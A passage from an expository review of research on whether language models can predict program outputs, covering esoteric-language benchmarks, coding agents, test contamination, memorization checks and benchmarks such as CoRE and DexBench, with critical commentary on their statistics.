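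Brainfuck, the best known of the five languages, has eight commands, which mostly move along a row of memory cells and change one cell at a time by 1. Adding one cell to the next takes the loop `[->+<]`, which repeatedly subtracts 1 from the first cell, moves right, adds 1 and moves back. A Befunge-98 program is a grid of characters, and execution can move across it in any direction. Whitespace programs consist entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks. Unlambda programs consist of nested functions, and Shakespeare programs look like plays.

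Sharma and Chopra wrote 80 problems, from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list. Each solution had to pass all six tests. The top models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript. In the esoteric languages, the best result was from GPT-5.4, which solved nine of the 80 problems (11.2%) in Befunge-98. It had the language's documentation and could revise each program up to five times after seeing the interpreter's output. No model solved a problem outside the easiest quarter in any of the five esoteric languages. Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised scores by an average of only 0.8 points.

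GPT-5.4's Brainfuck and Befunge-98 programs usually ran but often gave wrong results. All of its Whitespace programs were invalid, often because they included visible characters. The researchers checked whether tokenization was the cause and found that the models' tokenizers could reproduce a correct Whitespace program exactly.

Such languages are hard for people too. Few experienced programmers could write a sorting routine in Brainfuck without testing it, so a low score might reflect the language's awkwardness more than the model's lack of practice with it. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that the syntax is deliberately exotic, but argue that difficulty alone doesn't reduce models to such low scores, since models have solved mathematical Olympiad problems and made new discoveries in mathematics. But those problems were written in familiar notation, so this argument doesn't separate the effect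 of a language's rarity from the effect of its awkwardness. They accept that separating the two effects would take an invented language of similar complexity, with controlled amounts of it in the training data.

In an earlier abstract, listed by the ICLR conference, *EsoLang-Bench* claimed that high scores in common languages increasingly reflect memorization instead of genuine reasoning. The revised abstract more cautiously describes the benchmark as a measure of how well models generalize to languages outside their training data.

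### What changes when a model can run its code

In June 2026, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave the same 80 problems to coding agents. The agents could edit files, run programs as often as they liked and submit up to three solutions to each problem. The researchers left out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow. These are the average scores on the other four languages:

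| Agent's model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.3% |

The strongest agents often wrote Python programs that generated Brainfuck or Befunge-98 code instead of writing it themselves. This let them track memory cells with named variables and reuse parts that worked. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 1,884-byte Brainfuck program directly, and it failed. The model then wrote a Python generator, whose 24,500-byte output passed all six tests.

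When the researchers prohibited this method, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 27 Brainfuck problems instead of 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29 instead of 79. GPT-5.4 had solved only five in March with limited feedback, so being able to test code freely helped a great deal even without a generator.

Weaker agents gained little from a written description of the method. When given a library of working parts for such generators, without any solutions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 64 Brainfuck problems, up from 12, but Claude Haiku 4.5 solved only seven, up from four. Sonnet could use the parts once it had them, so its difficulty was apparently in building them.

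The results show that GPT-5.4 could learn to work in these languages during a session, which the March scores had not suggested. But an agent with an interpreter can run a Brainfuck program instead of predicting what it will do, so the results don't show that GPT-5.4 could make such predictions.

### Why a changed language is harder than a changed program

The low scores on exchanged operators seem to conflict with the near-perfect scores some models achieved on mutated programs. The contrast is clearest for o3-mini, which was right on 99.9% of Yang and colleagues' mutated list functions but on only 63% or 41% of the short programs with exchanged operators, depending on the style of the rules.

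The two tests require a model to ignore different habits. In a mutated bubble sort, the model has to set aside what bubble sort usually does, but `<` still means less-than, and knowing Python helps the model notice and apply the change. With exchanged operators, knowing Python makes the task harder, because the model has to replace the usual meaning at every operator, and a single lapse can make the answer wrong.

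Habit also best explains the difference in results between exchanged operators and new symbols in PLSemanticsBench. A model has to look up what the symbols mean in both cases, but only the exchanged operators have a familiar meaning that can lead it to a wrong answer.

However, habit could cause these errors in two ways. In one, the model never notices that the rules have changed. The prompt includes an instruction to follow the supplied rules but no warning that familiar operators have new meanings, and the change is easy to miss among 78 rules that otherwise look normal. A new symbol makes it obvious that the model has to consult the rules. If models are missing the change, clearer rules might help a lot. That would fit QwQ-32B's jump from 7% to 71% with the other style, but not o3-mini's drop.

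Alternatively, a model might apply the changed rules to most operators but sometimes revert to the ordinary ones. If errors are independent, a model that handles about 97.7% of exchanged operators correctly would get 20 in a row right about 63% of the time, while one that handles about 84% correctly would do so only about 3% of the time. Even a very low score therefore doesn't prove that a model never applied the changed rules. Occasional errors of this kind would also explain why exchanging the operators hurt Gemini 2.5 Pro more as programs got longer. Researchers could separate the two causes by counting how often a wrong answer is exactly what the ordinary rules would give.

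Program length and complexity also affect accuracy on their own. Without any rules in the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro got only 73% of the random programs right, compared with 93% of the hand-adapted ones. The gap between the translated and the random programs can't be due to the number of steps in a run, which is about the same for both. The random programs have far more text and much deeper nesting, which makes it harder to work out which lines run. Among the random programs, though, longer runs and more assignments were the best predictors of failure.

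Prompt length explains little. Exchanging the operators changes the content of the rules but hardly changes their length. Adding the ordinary rules to the prompt raised o3-mini's score on the hand-adapted programs from 94% to 100%, though it lowered the scores of some weaker models. Qwen2.5-32B, for example, fell from 50% to 33% when it answered directly.

Tokenization can't explain the results for exchanged operators either, because the programs have the same number of tokens as before. The Caucasian Albanian characters take more tokens, raising the median for the hand-adapted programs from 81 to 142. Thimmaiah and colleagues therefore repeated the test with new symbols that each take a single token. With written reasoning and the 78-rule style, GPT-4o mini scored 19.3% on the new symbols, slightly worse than its 21.8% on the Caucasian Albanian characters. This gives no sign that the extra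 tokens were the problem, though the check covered only one fairly weak model.

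## Contamination

Most tests of output prediction use ordinary programs, many of them public, so models may have seen the questions in training. Tests in invented languages instead use programs that models are unlikely to have seen. Researchers have several ways to detect or avoid contamination, but no one seems to have measured how much it raises current models' scores on CRUXEval or on LiveCodeBench, a test that gives a date for each question.

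### Four degrees of exposure

A model can meet a test question in training in more or less complete form. The NAND loop from the worked example gives an idea of the range:

| What the model saw in training | Example | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| The exact item with its answer | The loop, the input 00110 and the output 9 | Invalid, because the model can repeat the answer |
| The same program with another input | The loop with 00110, when the test asks about 0101 | Valid, but only for familiar programs |
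| The same algorithm in other code | A C++ solution to the same contest problem | Valid, but only for known algorithms |
| Many generated items in the test's format | Thousands of other short functions with inputs and outputs | Valid for such questions, but weaker evidence of other coding skills |

Memorized answers can reverse a ranking. *CoEval* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small open model, to memorize 200 published science questions. The model then answered all 200 correctly, while GPT-4o mini scored 84.5%. On 100 new questions, GPT-4o mini scored 81% and the small model 74%. The small model's perfect score was worthless as a measure of ability, but the training did improve its score on the new questions, which had been 53%.

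A question and its answer probably have to appear together in the training data to inflate scores much. *Contamination Means Overestimation?* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared LLaMA's and StarCoder's results on code they had seen in training with their results on altered versions of it. When the training data contained matching questions and answers, the models scored about 6% to 22% higher at writing code. The researchers found no significant effect when the data contained only the questions, only the answers, or both in separate places. They measured how closely the models' text resembled a reference solution, and did not test output prediction.

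A model that has seen a program with a different input still has to work out the new output. But if it has also read an explanation of the program, it may have an advantage, and its score may overstate how well it handles unfamiliar code. Knowing the algorithm from other code is almost unavoidable, and programmers rely on such knowledge too.

Training on generated items teaches models to predict the outputs of functions they have never seen. Execution data raised CRUXEval scores for Meta's small models, and *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) reports similar gains. But Meta's models got no better at repairing software, so a high CRUXEval score after such training is a poor guide to how well a model understands code in general.

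### Cheap answers, public programs

Adding a new input to an output-prediction test takes almost no effort, because running the program once gives the right answer, whereas someone has to solve each new question on a math test. If a function takes a list of three to five whole numbers from 0 to 5, there are 6³ + 6⁴ + 6⁵ = 9,288 possible inputs.

New programs are harder to find. Many tests take their programs from contest sites or popular open-source projects, which are also obvious sources of training data. Contest sites publish sample inputs with the correct outputs, so the answer to a test question may be public even if the question is new. Yang and colleagues, who designed the reversion test, took the inputs for their contest programs from these examples. A model could have learned the input and output from the problem statement and the program from someone's solution.

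Changing a program's input keeps a model from relying on a memorized answer, but it can also change the difficulty, because the program may take other branches or produce a longer result. A lower score on new inputs therefore doesn't prove that the model had memorized the old ones. In Spiess and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2 lost more points when only the prompt changed than when the inputs did.

### Searching the training data

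The most direct check is to search the training data for the test items. Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, searched parts of two public collections, the Pile and the Stack, for solutions to HumanEval and MBPP problems. They compared each official solution with every passage of the same length, counting the character edits needed to turn one into the other. They then compared the solution's structure with that of the 500 closest passages, ignoring names and spacing.

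The share of solutions with a perfect match on at least one of these measures was substantial:

| Test | Found in the Pile | Found in the Stack |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 12.2% | 18.9% |
| MBPP | 3.6% | 20.8% |

The creators of the Stack had already tried to remove both tests by matching text.

Each measure misses some copies. One passage in the Stack was an MBPP solution turned almost entirely into comments. It scored 91 out of 100 for similar text but 0 for similar structure, because the structural comparison ignores comments. Another passage, a function called `is_simple(graph)`, had the same structure as an MBPP function that checks whether all the items in a list differ. It scored 93 for structure but 79 for text. Comparing the structure of all the Python files in the Stack with the MBPP solutions would have taken an estimated 520,000 processor hours, so the researchers looked only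 at the closest passages.

StarCoderBase, a model trained on the Stack, solved 72% of the MBPP problems in the tenth whose solutions most closely matched code in the Stack, and 22% in the tenth whose solutions matched least closely. The problems whose solutions it had seen don't seem to have been easier, since models trained on the Pile generally did worse on them than on the rest. If they had been easier, that could have explained part of the gap, because easy problems may have more common solutions.

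*LessLeak-Bench* (Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues, 2025) searched StarCoder's training data for items from 83 software engineering tests. Software flagged 6,643 possible matches, which experienced programmers checked by hand. On average, only 4.8% of the items in Python tests had leaked, but every item in QuixBugs, a small set of faulty programs, had leaked. On APPS, a set of programming problems, StarCoder-7B's pass@1 was 4.9 times higher on leaked items than on the others.

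A leaked program can be the answer to a test that asks a model to write or repair code, such as HumanEval or APPS, but in output prediction the program is part of the question. Finding it in the training data therefore shows only that the model may know the program. To check whether the answer leaked, researchers would also have to search for the input and output.

Developers of leading models rarely publish their training data, so outsiders usually can't search it. *WinoWhat* (2025) points out that text searches also miss rephrased items. Inexact copies can help a model too. According to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), in one set of experiments, training on altered or partly hidden test items raised scores almost as much as training on clean data from the same field.

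### Clues in a model's behavior

Researchers who don't have the training data can look for signs of memorization in the model itself. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes a test in which a model is given part of a question, for example the first 60%, and has to continue it. If the model reproduces the rest, or gives the right answer without the whole question, the item was probably in its training data. This test could work well for CRUXEval, since nobody could deduce an arbitrary input such as [2, 6, 1, 3, 1] from the function. But a model that fails to complete the question may still reproduce a memorized answer when given the full question.

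Another clue is very low perplexity, which means that the model predicts the text very well and suggests that the text was in its training data. *Keep Evaluation Fair* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained DeepSeek-Coder on a quarter of the items from two code-writing tests. On one of these items, the model's solution went from wrong to correct, but none of the existing detection methods the researchers compared, including perplexity, identified the item as leaked. On another, the model's solution was still wrong after training.

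*Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) found that such signals identified heavily contaminated items almost perfectly but worked poorly when contamination was light. Those tests covered language and general knowledge, not code.

### Comparing scores before and after the cutoff

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2025) collected 612 problems that appeared on LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces between May 2023 and August 2024. Each problem is labelled with its contest date, so researchers can test a model only on problems that appeared after the model's knowledge cutoff.

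One of LiveCodeBench's four tasks is output prediction. Jain and colleagues built it from about 2,000 correct LeetCode solutions written by people. They kept programs of 100 to 500 characters that run for fewer than about 1,000 bytecode steps, and limited arithmetic much as CRUXEval does. They allowed at most six items per problem, which gave 479 items from 85 problems. Claude 3 Opus, one of the best models at the time, scored 36.5% when answering directly and 80.1% with written reasoning.

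Several models did much worse on newer LeetCode problems. On code-writing tasks, the base version of DeepSeek-Coder-33B scored about 60% on problems from May 2023 and about 0% on those from September, just after its cutoff. Jain and colleagues report a similar decline for DeepSeek models in output prediction. On AtCoder problems, scores stayed fairly steady from month to month, so contamination may depend heavily on which site a problem comes from.

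Later problems may also simply be harder, but then scores on Yang and colleagues' mutated programs should fall too. This table shows how much their output-prediction scores changed, in percentage points, between contest problems from before and after the cutoff:

| Model | Change on originals | Change on mutants | Extra drop on originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | −8.2 | +2.3 | 10.5 |
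| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | −12.3 | +1.5 | 13.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | −8.3 | +1.9 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | −7.0 | −4.6 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −4.6 | +1.1 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | −7.8 | −1.4 | 6.4 |
| GPT-4o | −1.8 | +1.7 | 3.5 |

All seven models lost more on the originals than on the mutants, which is consistent with contamination. The last column probably overstates how much contamination helped them, because familiarity with the original programs may also have lowered their scores on the earlier mutants. Each period has fewer than 200 problems, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. For the reasoning models in the same study, there was almost no gap across the cutoff.

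Question dates also stop helping to rule out contamination once models are trained on later data. LiveCodeBench's output-prediction items come only from May to November 2023, which was too early for the models Yang and colleagues wanted to test, so they had to collect newer programs. The leading models of 2026 almost certainly have later training cutoffs, so the dates of these items no longer help.

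### Rewriting the program

An equivalent rewrite changes a program's text but not its behavior. If a model has memorized the original text, a rewrite may disrupt its recall without making the task harder. De Koning, Asgari and colleagues used this idea in *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (April 2026) to study how models fix faulty Java code.

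Their software renamed variables, turned `for` loops into `while` loops, replaced `a > b` with `b < a`, and made similar changes that leave the code natural to read. Seven models tried to repair bugs from Defects4J, an old and widely used collection, and three of them also tried bugs from GitBug-Java, which dates from January to October 2023. Each model had ten attempts at the original code and ten at the rewritten code. These are the average success rates for some of the models:

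| Collection | Model | Bugs counted | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects4J | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 409 | 77.3% | 72.4% |
| Defects4J | GPT-4o | 349 | 65.9% | 61.9% |
| Defects4J | GPT-4o mini | 279 | 57.2% | 51.4% |
| Defects4J | Llama 3.1 8B | 179 | 35.1% | 19.1% |
| GitBug-Java | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37 | 68.1% | 68.4% |
| GitBug-Java | GPT-4o | 17 | 50.6% | 52.4% |
| GitBug-Java | GPT-4o mini | 15 | 55.3% | 46.7% |

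On Defects4J, all seven models scored 4.0 to 16.0 percentage points lower after the rewrite. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed one bug in all ten attempts on the original code and in none on the rewritten code. On GitBug-Java, the two strongest models' scores hardly changed, and GPT-4o mini's drop could be due to chance.

For four open models, the researchers also measured how well each model could predict the original file. Among the more predictable half of the bugs, success rates tended to drop more when the file was more predictable. The correlations ranged from 0.17 to 0.40, but the highest, for StarCoder2, was not statistically significant because that model fixed so few bugs. This pattern supports memorization as part of the explanation. For three of the four models, however, the drop grew again for the least predictable files, so unfamiliar code also made the models sensitive to small changes.

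De Koning and colleagues counted only bugs that a model had fixed at least once in their original form, which probably exaggerates the drops. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of fixing each of many bugs. In ten attempts it will fix about 65% of them at least once, and its average success rate on those will be about 15%. If it tried those bugs ten more times with the code unchanged, its average would fall to about 10%. This could explain much of StarCoder2's drop from 13.9% to 6.1%, but it matters less for models that fix most of their bugs reliably.

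The comparison between the two collections is also weaker than it looks. GitBug-Java's bugs date from just before the models' cutoffs in October or around November 2023, so some of them could have been in the training data. There were very few bugs to compare.

De Koning and colleagues limit their conclusions to program repair, and their method only partly carries over to output prediction. Because a rewritten program still has the same output, a model that recognizes it despite the new names and loops can give a memorized answer, so a steady score wouldn't rule out contamination. A lower score wouldn't prove contamination either, because the new version may be harder to trace. Changing the input as well as the code would make a memorized answer much less useful.

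### Generated programs and private tests

Researchers can avoid public code by generating programs from a grammar, a set of rules for building valid expressions. For their randomly sampled programs, Yang and colleagues defined a small language of list operations and gave each rule a probability. Their software starts with a rule for the whole program and fills each gap with a randomly chosen rule until no gaps are left. It then translates the result into Python and discards programs that crash or return the same output for all three test inputs. So many programs are possible that any one of them is unlikely to have appeared in training data. The researchers can also control the difficulty by limiting how deeply operations are nested.

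Such programs don't look much like the code people write, so a model's score on them may be a poor guide to its performance on real software. A developer who knows the grammar could also generate millions of similar programs for training, which would give the model plenty of practice in the format even though the test items would still be new.

A private test keeps its items out of public training data. WinoGrande, a test of common sense, keeps the answers to its public test questions private. Withholding only the answers would achieve little in output prediction, because anyone with the program and the input can run it to get the answer. Researchers would have to keep the programs and inputs private too, which would make it hard for others to check them for faults. Testing a closed model would still mean sending the questions to its developer's servers.

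### How contaminated are CRUXEval and LiveCodeBench?

Gu and colleagues released CRUXEval in January 2024, with new functions they had generated for the test using Code Llama. Models trained before the release are very unlikely to have seen the exact items. All 800 functions have been public since then, along with their inputs and outputs, so later models could have trained on them.

The published checks cover only related material. In 2024, Xu and colleagues compared their translated version of CRUXEval with the Stack v2, a huge collection of code from GitHub, and found an overlap of 0.8%. That figure doesn't measure overlap with the data later models learned from. *X-Coder* (2026) compared LiveCodeBench problems with two sets of training questions and found almost no shared text. It checked problem statements, not the programs and outputs in the prediction task, and didn't cover the data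 used in the models' earlier training.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured contamination in CRUXEval itself or in LiveCodeBench's output-prediction task, so its extent is unknown. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* takes most of its cases from LiveCodeBench, so its contamination is also unknown. Its questions about values partway through a run are probably less contaminated, because contest sites publish outputs but not intermediate states. Models score lower on those questions, but the questions are also harder, so the lower scores are not evidence that models had memorized the outputs.

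Researchers could check CRUXEval for contamination directly and with little effort. Gu and colleagues designed their method so that others could use it to generate new tests. Researchers could use the same generating model and filters to produce another 800 functions, then compare scores on the old and new sets. For a model that scores about 99%, chance alone would rarely cause a gap of more than two points. The comparison would reveal memorized answers but not the benefit of practice on similar items, because practice would raise both scores.

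## What a right or wrong answer shows

When a model predicts a program's output correctly, it is tempting to conclude that it can reason about what the program does. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The model did not guess the output.
2. It worked the output out from the program in the prompt, instead of remembering it.
3. The steps it took were correct.
4. It can do the same with other inputs and with other ways of writing the program.

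Mutated programs and contamination show how a model can answer correctly from memory. The other premises can also be false, and a wrong answer does not prove that the model cannot reason about the program.

### Guessing

A program that returns True or False has only two possible outputs, so guessing is often enough. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, give this example from LiveCodeBench:

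```python
def isAcronym(words, s):
    return s == "".join([w[0] for w in words])
```

Given the words "an" and "apple" and the string "a", the function joins the words' first letters into "aa" and returns False because "aa" differs from "a". Mistral 7B, a small open model, correctly answered False but gave the wrong reason, that "apple" does not begin with "a".

Suppose a model can work out 40% of a set of True-or-False questions and guesses the rest. It will score about 70%, and three of every seven right answers will be lucky guesses. If True and False are equally common, doubling the score and subtracting 100 points gives back the 40%. Often they aren't. `isAcronym` returns False for almost any words and string chosen at random, so a model that always answered False would be right almost every time. A better test asks about ten inputs, five that return True and five that return False.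 A model guessing at random would get all ten right about once in 1,024 attempts.

Feedback can also reveal the answer. When GraniteCode, another small model, first answered True, the researchers told it that this was wrong, which left only False.

### Right answers from wrong steps

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) argues that claims about reasoning must be supported by valid steps as well as right answers. Steps are valid if each follows the rules of the problem and they agree with each other and with the conclusion.

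Orvalho and Kwiatkowska checked this for nine models on the 479 output-prediction items of LiveCodeBench. Most of the models could try again after a wrong answer, up to five times. Experts then read the explanation behind every right answer without knowing which model had written it. These are the results for seven of the models:

| Model | Right answers | Share of right answers with flawed reasoning |
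|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 38.6% | 55.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 32.6% | 50.0% |
| SemCoder 7B | 48.0% | 16.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 62.6% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 50.5% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 100% | 0.2% |

The 0.2% for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 is about one answer per model. So on short contest programs, leading models rarely give a right answer with visibly wrong steps.

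The high figures for small models are harder to interpret because, in the published examples, Llama 3.2 and Mistral gave the answer before explaining it. An explanation that comes after the answer cannot have produced it, so a flawed one may only be a poor account of how the network reached the answer. SemCoder and Qwen2.5-Coder wrote their steps first in the examples, and far fewer of their right answers had flawed reasoning.

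The experts may also have been lenient. Two published examples of sound reasoning contain mistakes. In GraniteCode's second answer about `isAcronym`, the model wrongly gave the first letters of the two words as "an". In the other example, Llama 3.2 listed six points on a line and then correctly answered that there were seven.

### Do the written steps produce the answer?

Even when every step a model writes is correct, those steps may not be how it reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites an experiment in which changing the order of multiple-choice options lowered accuracy by up to 36%, but the models never mentioned the order in their explanations.

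Experiments with mazes show that a model can give a correct answer without writing correct steps first. Researchers trained small models to write out the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm, before giving a path. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) reports that these models often gave a correct path after invalid steps. According to *Position* (2025), models still reached high accuracy when trained entirely on irrelevant steps in place of the correct ones.

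Other evidence suggests that the steps matter more when a model needs them. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) measured how often each written step was necessary for the answer. The rate was below 18% for most general-purpose models, but 74% to 88% for the reasoning model o4-mini on five of six tasks. The tasks included classifying text and solving math problems, but apparently not predicting program outputs. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes similar findings, but also cites evidence that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

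When a model predicts the output of a hard program, the steps it writes out probably help it reach its answer, since models do much worse without them. The steps may contribute little on a short function that the model can answer directly.

Researchers can test whether a model uses its written steps by changing one and letting the model continue. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier experiments like this, in which researchers cut the reasoning of Claude models short, reworded it or inserted mistakes into it. In the NAND example, the total after three characters is 3. If a researcher changes it to 4 and the model then answers 10 instead of 9, the model used the written total. If it still answers 9, it may not have used the steps, or it may have corrected the mistake.

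### CoRE: several versions and intermediate values

*CoRE* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests two of the premises together. The benchmark measures whether a model can handle different programs that do the same thing, and whether it can predict the values partway through a run. It appeared in July in the findings of ACL, a language-technology conference.

The researchers had seven language models write solutions to 1,044 problems from HumanEval and LiveCodeBench, which produced 7,308 programs. They kept programs that passed all the tests, had enough branching, and shared no more than a set proportion of their tokens with other solutions to the same problem. Experts then checked these programs, which left 255 for 60 problems, an average of 4.3 per problem. Pairing each program with several inputs gave 1,978 output questions.

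Language models also used traces of real runs to write 243 questions about intermediate values, and the experts checked these questions as well. In one sample question, a loop updates the list [1, 5, 9]. On the second pass, the program multiplies 5 by 2, adds the item before it, and keeps the last digit. The model has to give the value the program stores, which is 1.

Gao and colleagues tested eight models with several prompts. The first two columns of scores below come from the prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning. The last two show the intermediate-value scores with that prompt and with a basic prompt that does not ask for steps.

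| Model | Outputs, average over versions | Outputs, all versions right | Intermediate values, basic prompt | Intermediate values, step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.8% | 87.9% | 19.0% | 64.9% |
| o3 | 94.7% | 82.4% | 9.7% | 67.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 90.4% | 64.8% | 68.0% | 64.8% |
| Claude 4.5 | 88.5% | 68.1% | 62.4% | 64.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 88.0% | 51.6% | 27.7% | 64.7% |
| Claude 3.7 | 87.4% | 56.0% | 61.9% | 63.0% |
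| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.2% | 34.1% | 62.9% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3 | 78.1% | 12.1% | 9.4% | 18.9% |

The researchers see two weaknesses here: a "robustness gap" between the average score and the score for getting every version right, and "superficial execution", in which a model predicts the output but not the intermediate values. Their main score for a problem is zero if the model gets any version wrong, and otherwise it is the share of intermediate questions answered correctly. GPT-5's main score was 15.9% with the basic prompt and 55.8% with the step-by-step one.

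Much of the robustness gap would appear even if the way a program was written had no effect on models' accuracy. If DeepSeek-V3.2 has a 90.4% chance of being right on each version, independently of the others, it will get every version of a program right about 65% of the time, given an average of 4.3 versions. Its actual score was 64.8%. The same calculation gives 87% for GPT-5, which scored 87.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored far below its calculated 53%, so the calculation doesn't explain every gap. Asking a model about the same version four times would show how much of the drop comes from repetition alone.

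Models typically did best on code written by models of their own family, which is better evidence that style matters. OpenAI's models, for example, scored 98.2% on code written by OpenAI models. Differences in difficulty can't easily explain this, because the code that was easiest for one family was not the easiest for the others.

The gap in intermediate values also has more than one possible cause. With the basic prompt, o3 scored 9.7% and the older Claude 3.7 scored 61.9%, though o3 was much better at predicting final outputs. The basic prompt is written for final outputs, so some models may have misunderstood the task. With step-by-step reasoning, seven of the eight models scored between 63% and 68%. Scores this close from such different models could mean that some questions were ambiguous or had wrong reference answers.

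There is still a gap, but it doesn't prove that the outputs came from bad reasoning. The model may have used a valid shortcut, as with the NAND loop, or made a new mistake when asked for the intermediate values in a separate question.

### Equivalent rewrites

CoRE compares programs that may use quite different methods. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska instead made small equivalent rewrites. Like De Koning and colleagues, they renamed variables, reversed comparisons and turned `for` loops into `while` loops. They also swapped the two branches of an if-else and "unrolled" loops by moving the last one or two passes out of the loop. These are three models' scores on LiveCodeBench:

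| Version | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% | 100% | 62.6% |
| Renamed variables | 98.5% | 68.1% | 76.6% |
| Reversed comparison | 81.0% | 76.0% | 58.5% |
| Swapped branches | 78.3% | 71.4% | 50.7% |
| `for` to `while` | 72.4% | 55.3% | 49.1% |
| Unrolled loop | 29.0% | 29.6% | 18.4% |

The researchers conclude that even the best models depend heavily on how code is written, but the scores for unrolled loops suggest another explanation. Programs without a suitable loop can't be unrolled, and if they still count in the total, they lower every model's score. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 both scored about 29%, as they would if only about 30% of the programs could be unrolled and they got nearly all of those right. On that assumption, Qwen2.5-Coder's 18.4% would mean it got about 61% of the unrolled programs right, almost the same as its original score.

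Some of the gains may be misleading too. The researchers created up to two renamed versions of each program and appear to count a program as solved if the model got either one right. That would give models up to two chances at a renamed program but only one at the original.

Neither problem explains why Gemini 3 fell to 68.1% when variables were renamed, since GPT-5.2's score shows that variables could be renamed in nearly all the programs. But Spiess and colleagues found the opposite pattern on CRUXEval, where renaming variables lowered GPT-5.2's score from 99.2% to 75.8% and Gemini 3 Pro's only to 98.4%. The new names may not have caused GPT-5.2's drop, since a change of prompt alone lowered its score about as much. Also on CRUXEval, Orvalho and Kwiatkowska found that GPT-5.2 rose from 86.0% to 87.0% and Gemini 3 fell from 76.8% to 66.2%. Because these results conflict, they don't show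 which model is more robust to renaming.

*Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) found that coding agents are also sensitive to how the surrounding code is written, and that the ranking of models by robustness can change when the models are used in a different agent.

Testing several inputs to the same program avoids the question of style. Spiess and colleagues tested models on ten changed inputs for each of 684 CRUXEval functions. Gemini 3 Pro got all ten right for 97.2% of the functions, GPT-5 Nano for 82.7% and GPT-5.2 for 56.1%. GPT-5.2 was right on 79.6% of the individual inputs. If its errors had been independent, it would have got all ten right for only about 10% of the functions. Its errors must therefore have been concentrated in particular functions, which a test with one input per function can't show.

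### Predicting a run and changing it

DexBench, the benchmark in *The Path Not Taken*, pairs two questions about the same program. In the forward question, the model must list the lines that run on a given input. In the backward question, it must change the input so that a particular part of the program that didn't run before now runs. The 445 pairs use 298 functions from CRUXEval, 100 from HumanEval and 47 from PythonSaga, a set of more complex programs.

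One of the CRUXEval functions removes a letter from a text:

```python
def f(text, value):
    ls = list(text)
    if (ls.count(value)) % 2 == 0:   # an even number of copies?
        while value in ls:
            ls.remove(value)         # the model must reach this line
    else:
        ls.clear()
    return ''.join(ls)
```

The original input is "abbkebaniuuwrzvr" and "m". The text contains no "m", and zero is even, so the program reaches the `while` loop but never enters it. Claude Sonnet 4 correctly explained that it needed a letter that occurs an even number of times, at least twice. It then chose "b", miscounting its three occurrences as four. Because three is odd, the program clears the list instead. The letter "a", which occurs twice, would have worked.

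The researchers tested 13 models. These are the first-attempt scores of the four best on the CRUXEval and PythonSaga functions:

| Model | Programs | Forward | Backward | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | CRUXEval | 91.9% | 94.3% | 87.6% |
| Grok 4 | CRUXEval | 85.6% | 93.0% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | CRUXEval | 89.9% | 81.2% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | CRUXEval | 67.4% | 72.1% | 51.0% |
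| Claude Sonnet 4 | PythonSaga | 59.6% | 91.5% | 55.3% |
| Grok 4 | PythonSaga | 55.3% | 93.6% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | PythonSaga | 36.2% | 83.0% | 29.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | PythonSaga | 6.4% | 57.4% | 4.3% |

Requiring a model to predict a program's output and also find an input that reaches a new branch is a stronger test in some ways. The model is less likely to guess both answers correctly, and memorizing the output doesn't give it the input. *The Path Not Taken* also argues that both questions draw on the same understanding of how a program runs.

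The scores give little support to that last claim. If one shared understanding decided both answers, models should tend to get both right or both wrong. But if the two results were unrelated, Claude Sonnet 4 would get both right on 86.7% of the CRUXEval functions, and it actually did so on 87.6%. For Grok 4, the figures are 79.6% and 79.9%. Knowing that one of these models got the forward question right therefore barely helps predict whether it will get the backward one right.

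Many of the errors also have little to do with understanding how a program runs. In 79 of Grok 4's 88 forward failures, the model listed lines that don't count as executable. The backward question has a similar problem, because models did better when they wrote an input from scratch than when they changed an existing one. On HumanEval functions, GPT-5 mini scored 93% when writing an input and 77% when changing one. Any input that reaches the branch counts as correct in both cases, so having the original input should not have made the task harder. A pair of questions that asked for an output and then for an input producing a different output would avoid disputes about which lines count.

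### Wrong answers with other causes

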